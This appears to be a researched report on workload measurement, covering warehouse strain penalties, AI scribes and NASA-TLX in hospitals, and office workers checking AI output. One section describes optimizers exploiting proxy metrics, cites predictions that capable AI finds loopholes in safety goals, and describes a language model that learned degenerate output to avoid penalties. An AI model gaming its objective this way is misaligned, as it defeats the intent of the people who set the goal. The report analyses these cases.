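An uneven split is sometimes fairer. If one picker has a bad shoulder and each squared unit of pace harms them 1.5 times as much as it harms their colleague, the penalty is lowest when the injured picker handles 200 items and the colleague handles 300. Weighting the penalty by person is the same idea as giving each agent a separate caring coefficient. But it requires the employer to hold health information about individuals, and the colleague may object.

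Job rotation raises the same issue. If two people swap between a job with a strain score of 9 an hour and one with a score of 3, they average 6 each. A penalty proportional to strain stays at 12, while one that sums the squared scores falls from 90 to 72. Whether rotation helps depends on how people get hurt. If damage comes from the total load over the day and grows faster than that load, sharing the heavy job helps. If a few very heavy lifts do the damage, rotation exposes two people to them instead of one. One test of the lifting equation linked back pain to a worker's most demanding lift, so an algorithm that uses only average strain could overestimate the benefit of rotation.

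### How an optimizer gets around a strain metric

Any metric is a proxy, and an optimizer penalized for one kind of strain will favor plans that replace it with another. In the invented example below, a firm chooses between two station layouts, and each unit of the measured strain carries a 10-point penalty.

| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Items per hour | 210 | 200 |
| Back strain | 4 | 2 |
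| Wrist strain | 4 | 8 |
| Score with no penalty | **210** | 200 |
| Score with a back penalty | 170 | **180** |
| Score with both penalties | **130** | 100 |

Without a penalty, the software chooses layout A because it is faster. Penalizing back strain makes it switch to layout B, which has lower output and more total strain. If wrist strain matters as much as back strain, the penalty leaves the workers worse off.

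The software ranks plans by score, and a plan that moves strain somewhere unmeasured scores better. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose software penalizes every kilogram of waste. The software may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because a high enough penalty just shuts the plant down. A warehouse that penalized the total weight people lifted could similarly end up with a job made of thousands of light, quick movements.

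Limits on work per fixed period can allow short bursts of intense work too. Suppose a rule allows 75 lifts in each quarter of an hour, an average of five a minute. Software could schedule 75 lifts in the last five minutes of one quarter and 75 in the first five minutes of the next. The worker would then lift 15 times a minute for ten minutes without breaking the rule. Applying the limit to any 15 consecutive minutes would prevent this, but it would still allow 75 lifts in five minutes followed by ten minutes of rest.

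*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) predicts the same difficulty in far more capable systems, which are likely to find loopholes in a safety goal that conflicts with their main goal. Ordinary planning software has fewer options, but it can search a very large number of schedules. Managers can also find loopholes, such as moving the hardest tasks to contractors whom the metric doesn't cover.

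### Closing the gaps

Measuring more kinds of strain can help. In the example, adding the wrist penalty brings back layout A. But every added penalty needs its own weight, and together they can overwhelm the task. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model whose separate penalties for repetition, lack of variety and other faults together outweighed its rewards. The model learned to echo simple text as the safest strategy, and the researchers had to cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent. Warehouse software with the same problem would assign hardly any work, though a manager would probably switch the penalties off long before that.

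Setting separate limits for strain on the back, wrists and shoulders avoids having to weigh strain on one against strain on another. If no plan satisfies all the limits at the required output, the software can report that the site needs more people or better equipment. Applying the limits to each person also prevents the software from overloading one worker to spare another. But it can still push everyone up to every limit at once, which may be unsafe even if each limit is safe on its own.

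A firm can also restrict what the software controls. A planner that only decides which order comes next has fewer ways to cause strain than one that also sets the pace, assigns the shifts and chooses the shelf heights. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) provides some theoretical support for this approach, though its subject is catastrophe caused by highly capable AI. It proves that under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed and imperfect objective with enough skill leads to catastrophe, and that constraining capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

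None of these measures helps with a kind of harm that nobody thought to include. To detect such harm, an auditor can keep some measures out of the optimizer. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a similar principle. Its agents were trained on one objective and then scored on others they had never encountered, to see whether they had kept the ability to do well on a wide range of goals. For a warehouse, the hidden measures could be grip strength at the end of a shift, pain reported to an outside researcher, or how often people leave a particular job. If the planner's own strain score improves while these get worse, the score has probably stopped measuring what it should.

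A held-back measure loses its value once it starts to guide the software. If managers see the grip-strength results every month and adjust the algorithm's weights until the results improve, grip strength becomes another target, and the new plans may shift strain from the hands to the knees. An auditor can delay this by changing the measures from year to year or by telling the firm only which jobs failed. The firm then knows less about what to fix, so the auditor has to decide each time how much to reveal.

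## AI note-taking and clinicians' mental workload

Hospitals have bought AI note-taking tools largely to relieve their staff. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites a time study in which doctors spent 49 percent of the office day on records and desk work and 27 percent face to face with patients. They then did another hour or two of record-keeping in the evening. Randomized trials suggest that the tools reduce workload, but it is less clear whether the benefit will last once hospitals adjust clinicians' schedules.

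### From writing notes to checking them

An ambient AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the note for the patient's electronic record. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes the process at Stanford. The doctor records the visit with a phone app, and within minutes the software fills in four sections: history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. The doctor then reviews the draft.

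The AI scribe removes much of the typing, and the doctor no longer has to remember every detail until there is time to write it down. But the doctor now has to check the draft for errors. A missing symptom is especially hard to spot because nothing on the screen points to it.

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that in simulated primary care visits, documentation took up 36.3 percent of the visit without a scribe and 11.2 percent with one. The visits were not significantly shorter overall, partly because clinicians spent extra time reviewing and editing the drafts. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a 2026 study of emergency departments, suggests that scribes may shift mental work from writing to checking. Nobody knows how much work shifts this way. Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies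 of clinical AI and found none that used a validated tool to measure the effort of checking.

### How NASA-TLX works

Researchers usually measure the workload of people using such tools with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), the questionnaire used in the cobot experiments. Hart and Staveland developed it for aviation. According to *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, three of its six scales cover the task's demands (mental, physical and temporal), and the other three cover how the person deals with the task (performance, effort and frustration). After finishing a task, the person rates each scale from 0 to 100. A high mark for performance means the person thinks they did badly.

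The raw score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted score, the person also looks at all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that mattered more to the workload. If scale i has the rating rᵢ and the person picked it wᵢ times, the score is

(Σ rᵢ × wᵢ) ÷ 15.

In the invented example below, a doctor rates an evening of typing notes and an evening of checking AI drafts, with the same weights for both.

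| Scale | Weight | Typing notes | Checking drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 55 | 70 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 70 | 50 |
| Performance | 3 | 30 | 40 |
| Effort | 2 | 65 | 50 |
| Frustration | 1 | 50 | 40 |
| **Raw score** | | **50** | **43** |
| **Weighted score** | | **55** | **54** |

The raw score falls by 7 points, but the weighted score hardly changes because the scale this doctor considers most important is one of the two that got worse.

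Studies of doctors often use a shorter version that drops the performance and frustration ratings and adds up the other four, for a total between 0 and 400. In the example, this total falls from 220 to 180, even though mental demand rises by 15 points.

### Should one number combine the scales?

Those who use a single score have evidence that the way it is calculated rarely matters. *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care*, a review, reports that dropping the weights does not make the NASA-TLX questionnaire less sensitive. *Cognitive tasks and combined statistical methods* cites a test of the French version that found a strong correlation between weighted and raw scores. Even one question may be enough for some purposes. In a comparison by Hill, described in *Research on Task Complexity Measurements in Human—Computer Interaction*, NASA-TLX and a single-question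 scale of overall workload were the most sensitive of four methods and the most accepted by users, though NASA-TLX gave more detail.

One argument against using a single score is that the six scales measure different things. *Subjective Workload and Cognitive Failure Among Emergency Nurses* treats them as distinct components of workload, so one can rise while another falls. The total then depends on which components the researcher includes. Weighted and raw scores can agree well across many tasks but still disagree when a tool replaces one kind of demand with another, as in the example. A total is enough to assess whether people find a job easier overall, but researchers need the separate scales to find out whether a scribe has replaced typing with mentally harder checking. Gong and colleagues recommend that future studies report each scale.

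### Can people report their workload afterwards?

Clinicians probably overestimated the time they saved in one medical group's pilot, described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*. Computer logs showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. In a survey of all users, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The two figures cover different periods of the day, but frequent users should have saved the most.

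Mental workload is harder to verify than time because no log records it. Clinicians also know whether they have a scribe, and those who expect it to help may rate their work as easier. In the emergency department study, clinicians typed fewer characters and finished notes earlier, which makes their lower workload ratings more believable, but they could type less and still find it hard to check the AI's notes.

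The wording of the questions may also miss the effort of checking AI drafts. Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, asked clinicians how mentally demanding it was "to write your notes", how rushed the writing felt, and how hard they had to work at it. A clinician who now mostly corrects drafts could truthfully answer that writing is easy without counting the work of correcting.

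### Burnout scales

Burnout questionnaires measure a lasting condition rather than the effect of a single task. The Professional Fulfillment Index has separate scales for work exhaustion and disengagement from other people. The Mini-Z covers burnout, stress and the work environment, and a higher total is better. Its single burnout question has five possible answers, and researchers normally count anyone at 3 ("I am beginning to burn out...") or above as burned out.

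This cut-off can make a modest improvement look large. A doctor whose score falls from 3 to 2 no longer counts as burned out, but one whose score falls from 5 to 3 still does. Olson and colleagues reported that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after they began using a scribe. The study had no control group, so other changes at work could have caused part of the fall.

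### The randomized trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial at UCLA that randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The table gives the change compared with usual practice, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
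|---|---|---|
| Time spent on notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Mini-Z (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |

The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the effect on notes the scribes drafted may have been larger. But Gong and colleagues make the reductions in task load look larger than they are by putting them at 24 to 40 points and comparing them with a 10-point threshold for a meaningful change. That threshold applies to a 100-point scale, on which the UCLA reductions are about 10 points for DAX and 8 for Nabla.

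Doctors reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally" with both AI scribes. Most were omissions or wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, and there was one mild patient safety event. Doctors can only report the errors they notice, so a survey can't measure how many they missed when signing their notes.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a test of the scribe Abridge with 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the University of Wisconsin. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to start using the scribe in one of three waves over 24 weeks, and compared those who had it with those still waiting.

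A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5 (interval 0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment did not improve significantly. After the researchers excluded extreme values, time on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day (interval 15 to 26). The fall in work outside normal hours, about 11 minutes, was no longer significant.

The Wisconsin team also scored 7,966 notes for quality. The notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 3.97, their lowest score, for drawing information together. These averages are good, but they don't indicate how many notes contained a dangerous error.

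Neither trial establishes whether mental demand rose while other demands fell. Hudson and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*. They asked 40 clinicians in Kansas to use Abridge in one clinic session and their usual method in another, in random order. The total for mental demand, temporal demand and effort was 221 out of 300 with the usual method and 118 with Abridge. Mental demand fell by 49 percent, slightly more than the other two, which is evidence against the idea that checking replaced typing with harder thinking. But the clinicians were a convenience sample, and a single session is weak evidence of how carefully they would check drafts after six months.

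*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger crossover trial of two scribes, which enrolled 160 clinicians. All were volunteers, as in much scribe research, and people who dislike the idea of a scribe may benefit less from one.

### When time and workload disagree

Doctors who used DAX at UCLA saved no measurable time, yet their task load fell at least as much as it did with Nabla. The scribe may have made their work easier without making it faster. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians described less mental effort and more attention to the patient. Alternatively, the UCLA doctors may have expected to feel better and answered accordingly. DAX may also have saved a little time that the trial was too small to detect. According to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the UCLA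 paper, the difference in time between the two products was only just significant.

In the medical group's pilot, clinicians spent less time on notes and reported that writing them was less work, but burnout did not change significantly. Notes are only one cause of burnout, so an AI scribe could make them easier to write without much changing how clinicians feel about the job.

A hospital would have rejected DAX if it had looked only at minutes saved, and might have rejected the pilot's scribe if it had looked only at burnout. Minutes are easier to verify, but counting them is a poor substitute for asking clinicians about their workload.

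### Who keeps the time?

When an AI scribe saves a clinician time, the clinician can spend it on patients or other paperwork or go home earlier, or the hospital can fill it with more visits. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) studied changes in clinicians' time use and visit numbers at five American health systems, comparing 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe with 6,772 who did not.

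For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, AI scribes reduced documentation time by 16.0 minutes and total time in the record system by 13.4. Clinicians may have spent the difference on other tasks in the system, such as answering messages or reviewing old notes. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Clinicians with a scribe also had 0.49 more visits a week than expected from the comparison group, an increase of 1.7 percent.

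For a clinician with two eight-hour clinic days a week and 30-minute visits, the scribe would save about 27 minutes a week in the record system, and the extra visits would take up 15 of them. This rough estimate suggests that extra visits used a substantial part of the time saved. The results varied widely between groups.

| | Record time saved per eight scheduled hours | Extra visits a week |
|---|---|---|
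| Primary care | 25.0 minutes | 0.18 (−0.47 to 0.83) |
| Medical specialties | 9.9 minutes | 0.67 (0.29 to 1.05) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 39.3 minutes | 1.94 (0.95 to 2.94) |
| Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of visits | 21.3 minutes | 1.02 (0.48 to 1.57) |

Primary care clinicians saved far more time than specialists but did not clearly add visits, so saving time does not necessarily lead to seeing more patients. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw more patients and did about 20 minutes less work outside scheduled hours, so both they and their employers seem to have benefited.

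None of the five health systems required clinicians to book extra patients in return for an AI scribe. Weekly visits fell in both groups, by about 1.5 among clinicians with a scribe and 1.8 among the others, so the scribe may have slowed a decline rather than added visits. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways the analysis could not adjust for.

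Hospitals can also profit without adding visits. UCSF reports that its doctors with scribes had 2.8 percent more visits but billed 5.8 percent more relative value units, the American measure of billable medical work. That implies about 3 percent more billing per visit. More detailed notes could explain this, since diagnoses in AI-drafted notes at Wisconsin matched the final billing codes better than diagnoses in human-written notes. UCSF also supplied data to Rotenstein and colleagues, so its increase in visits does not independently confirm theirs.

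As the Wisconsin hospital extended the AI scribe to 556 clinicians, it cut the number with a virtual scribe from 250 to 35, and the cost of that service fell by $4.4 million. The AI may be a relief to clinicians who used to type their notes, but those who already had a scribe may gain much less, or may even have more to correct.

### Radiologists and alerts

By contrast, an earlier survey of Chinese radiologists found more burnout among those who used AI (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*). The association was stronger with greater use, and especially strong among radiologists with heavy workloads or a low opinion of AI. *Radiologist burnout*, a review published in January 2026, reports that among the survey's 6,726 radiologists, 40.9 percent of AI users were burned out, compared with 38.6 percent of the others.

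The difference is small, and the survey could not show what caused it. Busy hospitals may have been quicker to buy AI, in which case the workload came first. The software has also changed since the survey. Later research has not resolved the question. The 2026 review describes only one other study that used validated questions to link AI with radiologist burnout, and it was also a survey of Chinese staff at a single point in time.

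A few studies have measured workload directly. In a German hospital, Wenderott and colleagues tested software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans. NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly, but average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. Kandaswamy and colleagues found that an AI warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, raised workload scores in a children's emergency department from 43 to 57. But Lopez-Rippe and colleagues reported lower workload among trainee radiologists who used a tool that supplied relevant medical knowledge. Gong and colleagues rate the evidence on imaging and alert systems as very uncertain.

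The type of task probably explains much of the contrast between radiology software and scribes. A scribe drafts a note the doctor would otherwise have to write, so checking the draft replaces the longer job of writing it. When software marks a scan, the radiologist still has to read the whole image, so checking the marks is extra work. This resembles the experiment Bainbridge described, in which operators made every decision themselves and also checked the computer's. Radiologists could save time by skipping scans the software marks as normal, but then nobody would catch the cases it missed.

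### What short trials miss

In the randomized UCLA trial, doctors with Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, but doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster. Comparing the Nabla group only with its own earlier times would have put the scribe's effect at 41 seconds, almost twice the 23-second difference between the groups. Many of the largest reported drops in burnout come from before-and-after studies without a control group.

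A trial's result may still not hold elsewhere. When Gong and colleagues combined three before-and-after studies of scribes, the odds of burnout fell by about half on average. But three studies are too few to give a narrow prediction interval, the range in which the effect at a new site would probably lie. Theirs ran from a 94 percent fall in the odds to almost a fourfold rise.

Short trials can also miss changes in workload, because hospitals can change appointment schedules long after a two-month trial ends. Even Rotenstein and colleagues' estimates are most reliable only for the first five months. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and the scribe saves a minute on each note. The clinic can let the doctor finish 20 minutes earlier or add another 20-minute visit. If it adds the visit, the doctor goes home at the same time as before but has had one more conversation and made one more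 set of decisions. A questionnaire about writing notes would still show an improvement, because it doesn't measure the work of the extra visit.

A longer trial could test this by randomly assigning whole clinics either to keep their old number of visits or to set their own, then following workload for a year. Outside a trial, a clinic could cap visits at the old number when it introduces a scribe. NASA-TLX would work poorly as a penalty in scheduling software, because clinicians would have a reason to report higher scores if they knew that low ones would bring them more patients. It is better suited to an outside audit that keeps individual answers confidential.

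Such an audit would have to continue after the trial, since the product can change too. Afshar and Baumann warn that a vendor can update a scribe without notice, so the version in week 15 may work differently from the one in week 2. Their team therefore tracks documentation figures over rolling two-week periods and investigates sudden shifts. Adding visits per session and work outside scheduled hours to those checks would show whether the time saved was going toward seeing extra patients.

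## Office workers who supervise AI tools

A doctor with an AI scribe gets one draft per patient, so the number of appointments limits how many drafts the doctor has to check. Most office work has no such limit. An analyst can ask a chatbot for another version of a report at any time, and a programmer can have several AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) writing code at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers mostly judge these agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. This makes the mental load on whoever approves the work a side effect.

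Workers who use AI often say their days are fuller than before. Measurements of their time and workload are less consistent, and the one large randomized trial found that AI saved time.

### The checking bottleneck

An AI tool can produce drafts faster than a worker can check them. The worker is still responsible for what goes out, so they can't pass drafts on unchecked. The drafts pile up, and the worker's pace comes to depend on the queue.

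Suppose a worker answers customer complaints. Writing a reply takes 24 minutes and checking it takes 6, so the worker finishes two an hour. An AI tool then drafts eight replies an hour. Requesting each draft takes the worker a minute, and checking it still takes 6 minutes.

| | Writing by hand | Checking AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Replies per hour | 2 | 8 |
| Writing or requesting | 48 minutes | 8 minutes |
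| Checking | 12 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Time left | 0 | 4 minutes |

Output rises fourfold, and checking grows from a fifth of the hour to four fifths. The worker can just keep up, but only if the drafts never need correcting. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), a mathematical model of firms that use AI, puts the time an expert spends on each unit of AI-assisted work at

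t_v + h × t_c,

where t_v is the time to check it, h is the probability of an error and t_c is the time to correct one. If a quarter of the replies need an 8-minute correction, the average is 6 + 0.25 × 8, or 8 minutes. With the minute for the request, each reply takes 9 minutes, and eight of them take 72.

In six hours, 48 drafts arrive and the worker finishes 40. The worker can stay 72 minutes late to clear the other eight, or keep up by cutting each check from 6 minutes to 4.5. If the firm counts only replies sent, the shorter checks look like the better choice until customers complain about missed errors.

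The ratio in the example is plausible. Jason Lemkin, whose company SaaStr has moved 60 percent of its sales work to AI agents, estimates that managing an agent takes three to four hours a week, about the same as managing an employee. But the agent works 168 hours a week instead of 40, according to *AI Brain Fry*, an article in the newsletter The Work Forward. Each hour of management therefore covers about four times as many hours of work. *AI Brain Fry* also cites Anthropic research in which people questioned the AI's reasoning less often, and overlooked missing context more often, when its output looked polished.

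The argument depends on checking time staying fixed, but it may change. If the tool becomes reliable enough for the worker to read only one reply in four, checking goes back to 12 minutes an hour. Reading so few may be sensible for routine complaints, but less so for contracts. Checking time also depends on the size of the task. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to review. Someone who approves the steps of a longer task has to follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done, so each check could take longer.

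### Eight months at a technology company

In the Harvard Business Review article *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, describe how AI changed work at an American technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025, they observed people in the office two days a week, followed the company's internal messages and held more than 40 long interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

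Employees took on work that used to belong to others. Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Some of this work might previously have justified hiring someone. The change also created work for engineers, who had to correct their colleagues' AI-assisted code, coach them and finish their incomplete work. Engineers gave much of this help in chat threads or at someone's desk, so a count of formal code reviews would have missed it.

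Work also spread into breaks. People sent prompts during lunch, in meetings or while a file loaded, and some sent one last prompt before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. They lost unscheduled moments of rest, as did the picker who no longer walks between shelves. Some realized only later that their breaks no longer helped them recover.

Many workers also kept several tasks going at once, such as writing code by hand while an AI produced an alternative version. They had to switch attention often and check more results. As faster work became normal, people expected more of it and so relied on AI for still more tasks. One engineer said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

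An ethnography like this is a good way to show how one event leads to another. The researchers could learn that a designer had started writing code and that an engineer then had to repair it, which is much stronger evidence that AI caused the extra work than a correlation would be. Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that the researchers had started without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work, so they were less likely to see only what they expected.

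But Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison company and published no figures for workload before and after. A firm of 200 people can become busier because it wins customers or stops hiring, and employees may attribute the change to the most visible new thing in the office. They call the research "in-progress". The study shows that AI can intensify work without an order from management, but one company is not enough to support the general claim in the title.

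### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and researchers from the University of California, Riverside, reported the results of a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers, all at large companies according to BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). The survey defined "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools excessively, "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 percent of those who used AI said they had experienced it.

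The question is a weak measure because it asks whether people have "ever" felt this fatigue, so one bad afternoon counts the same as daily exhaustion. It also asks people to identify the cause of their fatigue. Without a matching question about other work, the 14 percent figure cannot show that AI is more tiring than spreadsheets or meetings. BCG's summaries do not mention testing the question against an established scale such as NASA-TLX.

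Oversight was the most tiring way of using AI. Workers who had to monitor AI tools closely reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload, according to The Decoder. The size of these differences is hard to judge without knowing the rating scales. For example, a rise in average effort from 3.00 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5 is a 14 percent increase, but it would be a 21 percent increase if the same five answers were numbered 0 to 4.

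ITPro reports that brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26 percent, followed by human resources at 19 percent and software development at 18 percent. In legal departments it was only 6 percent. Julie Bedard, one of the BCG researchers, suggested that marketers suffer more because it is harder to tell when their work is good enough. That would make each check take longer. The low figure for lawyers does not fit the bottleneck explanation well, since they have strong reasons to check everything, but they may have used fewer AI tools.

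The survey also found that workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15 percent lower. Axios reported that such use can reduce brain fry, but the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, reports that mental fatigue was no lower. The same person could have less burnout without less fatigue, because they may be glad to be rid of a tedious task but still tired after checking an AI's work all afternoon.

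The survey found associations, not causes. People with brain fry were more likely to want to quit (34 percent, against 25 percent of those without it) and reported 39 percent more major errors. The Work Forward, whose author is a senior adviser to BCG, writes that brain fry "generates" the errors, but chaotic jobs may lead people to make more mistakes, use more AI and want to leave. BCG's own summary says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

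BCG concludes that fatigue depends less on how much AI people use than on how organizations shape its use. This conclusion is convenient for BCG, which sells companies advice on AI. It may still be right, but it needs support from studies that don't rely on workers' own explanations of why they are tired.

### What activity logs show

ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computer use, compared the work of 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) reports that time spent in every category of work rose, by 27 to 346 percent. Time spent on email rose by 104 percent and on chat by 145 percent.

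These increases are too large to take at face value. If the categories covered most of the working day, a rise of at least 27 percent in each would lengthen a day of nearly nine hours to more than eleven. But across the company's full data on 163,638 employees, the average day became 2 percent shorter between 2023 and 2025. The comparison may have included people whose jobs were growing, or who had previously done less of their work on monitored computers.

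AI also seems too small a part of most people's day to have had such an effect. In ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), 57 percent of employees spent less than 1 percent of their hours in AI tools, or about five minutes a day. ActivTrak reports no comparison group for the before-and-after figures, but it does for focused time, which fell by 9 percent among AI users and hardly changed among others. However, its indicator of burnout risk fell by 22 percent across the whole workforce, so its data do not consistently show more strain.

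In a randomized trial that Microsoft ran at 66 large firms, half of 7,137 workers got access to its Copilot assistant in the programs they already used. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that these workers spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the others. This figure includes people who were offered Copilot but didn't use it, so it isn't skewed by who chose to use the tool. Workers who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31 percent reduction.

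Time in meetings did not change significantly. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, suggests that people may have used more efficient meetings to do more, such as adding brainstorming sessions, instead of spending less time in them. Microsoft sells Copilot, but random assignment makes the trial's email result much stronger evidence than ActivTrak's. The trial doesn't show whether people felt less tired, because they could have spent the time they saved on email doing harder work.

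When AI saves one person time, it can also give someone else more work to check. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), Xu, Medappa and colleagues looked for this effect in logs from July 2020 to July 2022 for Microsoft's open-source software projects, which outsiders can contribute code to. The first version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, officially supported only five programming languages, so they compared contributors who worked in those languages with contributors who worked in others.

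After its release, the most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5 percent more code and submitted 19 percent fewer changes of their own. Some of the least active contributors submitted 43.5 percent more changes. The code needed 2.4 percent more rework before projects accepted it. This fits Ranganathan and Ye's observation that experienced people were checking work that AI had made easier for others to produce.

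The fall of 19 percent may be partly a statistical artefact. Xu and colleagues chose the core group by how active its members had been before the release, and people picked for an unusually busy year tend to be less busy the next. Their published formula has no separate term for the change among equally active people in the comparison languages. The increase in reviewing is more convincing, because the same artefact should have reduced reviewing. But the logs don't show who used Copilot, and they end long before coding agents became common.

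*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a two-year study of code-completion software in which other developers instead moved towards core coding and away from project management. The effect seems to depend on whether a developer mostly writes code or approves other people's.

### Measuring mental workload

Logs can show that someone spends more time reviewing, but not how hard the reviewing is. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) measured mental effort in 20 computer science students. Each student read six pieces of code, three of them with help from Google's Gemini chatbot, and took a short quiz without AI after each piece. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower responses suggest the main task leaves less attention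 to spare.

| Measure | Effect of AI help |
|---|---|
| Reaction time while reading | 12.7% slower |
| Reaction time during the quiz | 6.9% slower |
| NASA-TLX score | No significant change |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 3.22 with AI, 3.23 without |

Overall, reaction times were 11.2 percent slower with AI. Some students checked Gemini's explanations against the code, so they had two things to read and compare. About a quarter relied on the explanations instead of the code. The students were still slower during the quiz, when they no longer had Gemini. White and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had understood the code less thoroughly.

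The paper also concludes that people do not notice the extra load, but this is less certain. The analysis had 8,048 reaction times but only about 120 NASA-TLX questionnaires, so it could detect much smaller changes in reaction time than in reported load. Students also filled in the questionnaire after the quiz, which may have been what they remembered best. Half of them rarely or never used AI models, and Gemini was on a second screen, so experienced programmers with AI built into their software might find the work easier. Greater effort can also reflect deeper engagement, though the quiz was too easy to show whether it helped students learn.

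*Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that software developers rated AI-assisted tasks as more mentally demanding than other tasks. For four days, 21 developers at the software company SAP recorded each task, whether they used AI for it and how demanding it was. Tasks with AI scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for task type and duration. By comparison, programming and similar work scored about 1.4 points higher than miscellaneous tasks, such as those outside development and meetings.

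The difference could arise because developers turn to AI when a task is hard. Sorting tasks into three broad groups does not remove this problem, since fixing a typo and finding an obscure fault both count as development. The same developers tended to agree that AI made their work less mentally demanding overall. They may not list an easy chore that AI finishes in two minutes, which would make the listed tasks seem harder than the day's work felt as a whole.

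Brandebusemeyer and colleagues also gave the developers wristbands that recorded heart rate, sweat and skin temperature. Of 11 measures, only variability in skin temperature improved predictions of their ratings, and it explained 1.4 percent of the variation. Firms that want to track mental strain automatically would learn far more from what people are working on.

In a field study of programmers, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), some participants noticed only after several tasks that the performance scale on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire runs in the opposite direction to the others. Using the same questionnaire, one of the 39 studies reviewed in *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025) found that Copilot reduced effort and mental demand for novice programmers. Copilot also reduced perceived workload in supervised sessions at SAP when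 developers used it in a way that suited the task.

Programmers' work changes as they use AI for longer. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. In the second survey, 82 percent of respondents said they spent less time writing code because of AI. Their work shifted modestly from creating code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it. Vella and Blincoe call directing, evaluating and correcting AI "supervisory engineering work". Engineers consistently considered themselves more productive, but their ratings of mental load and concentration got worse.

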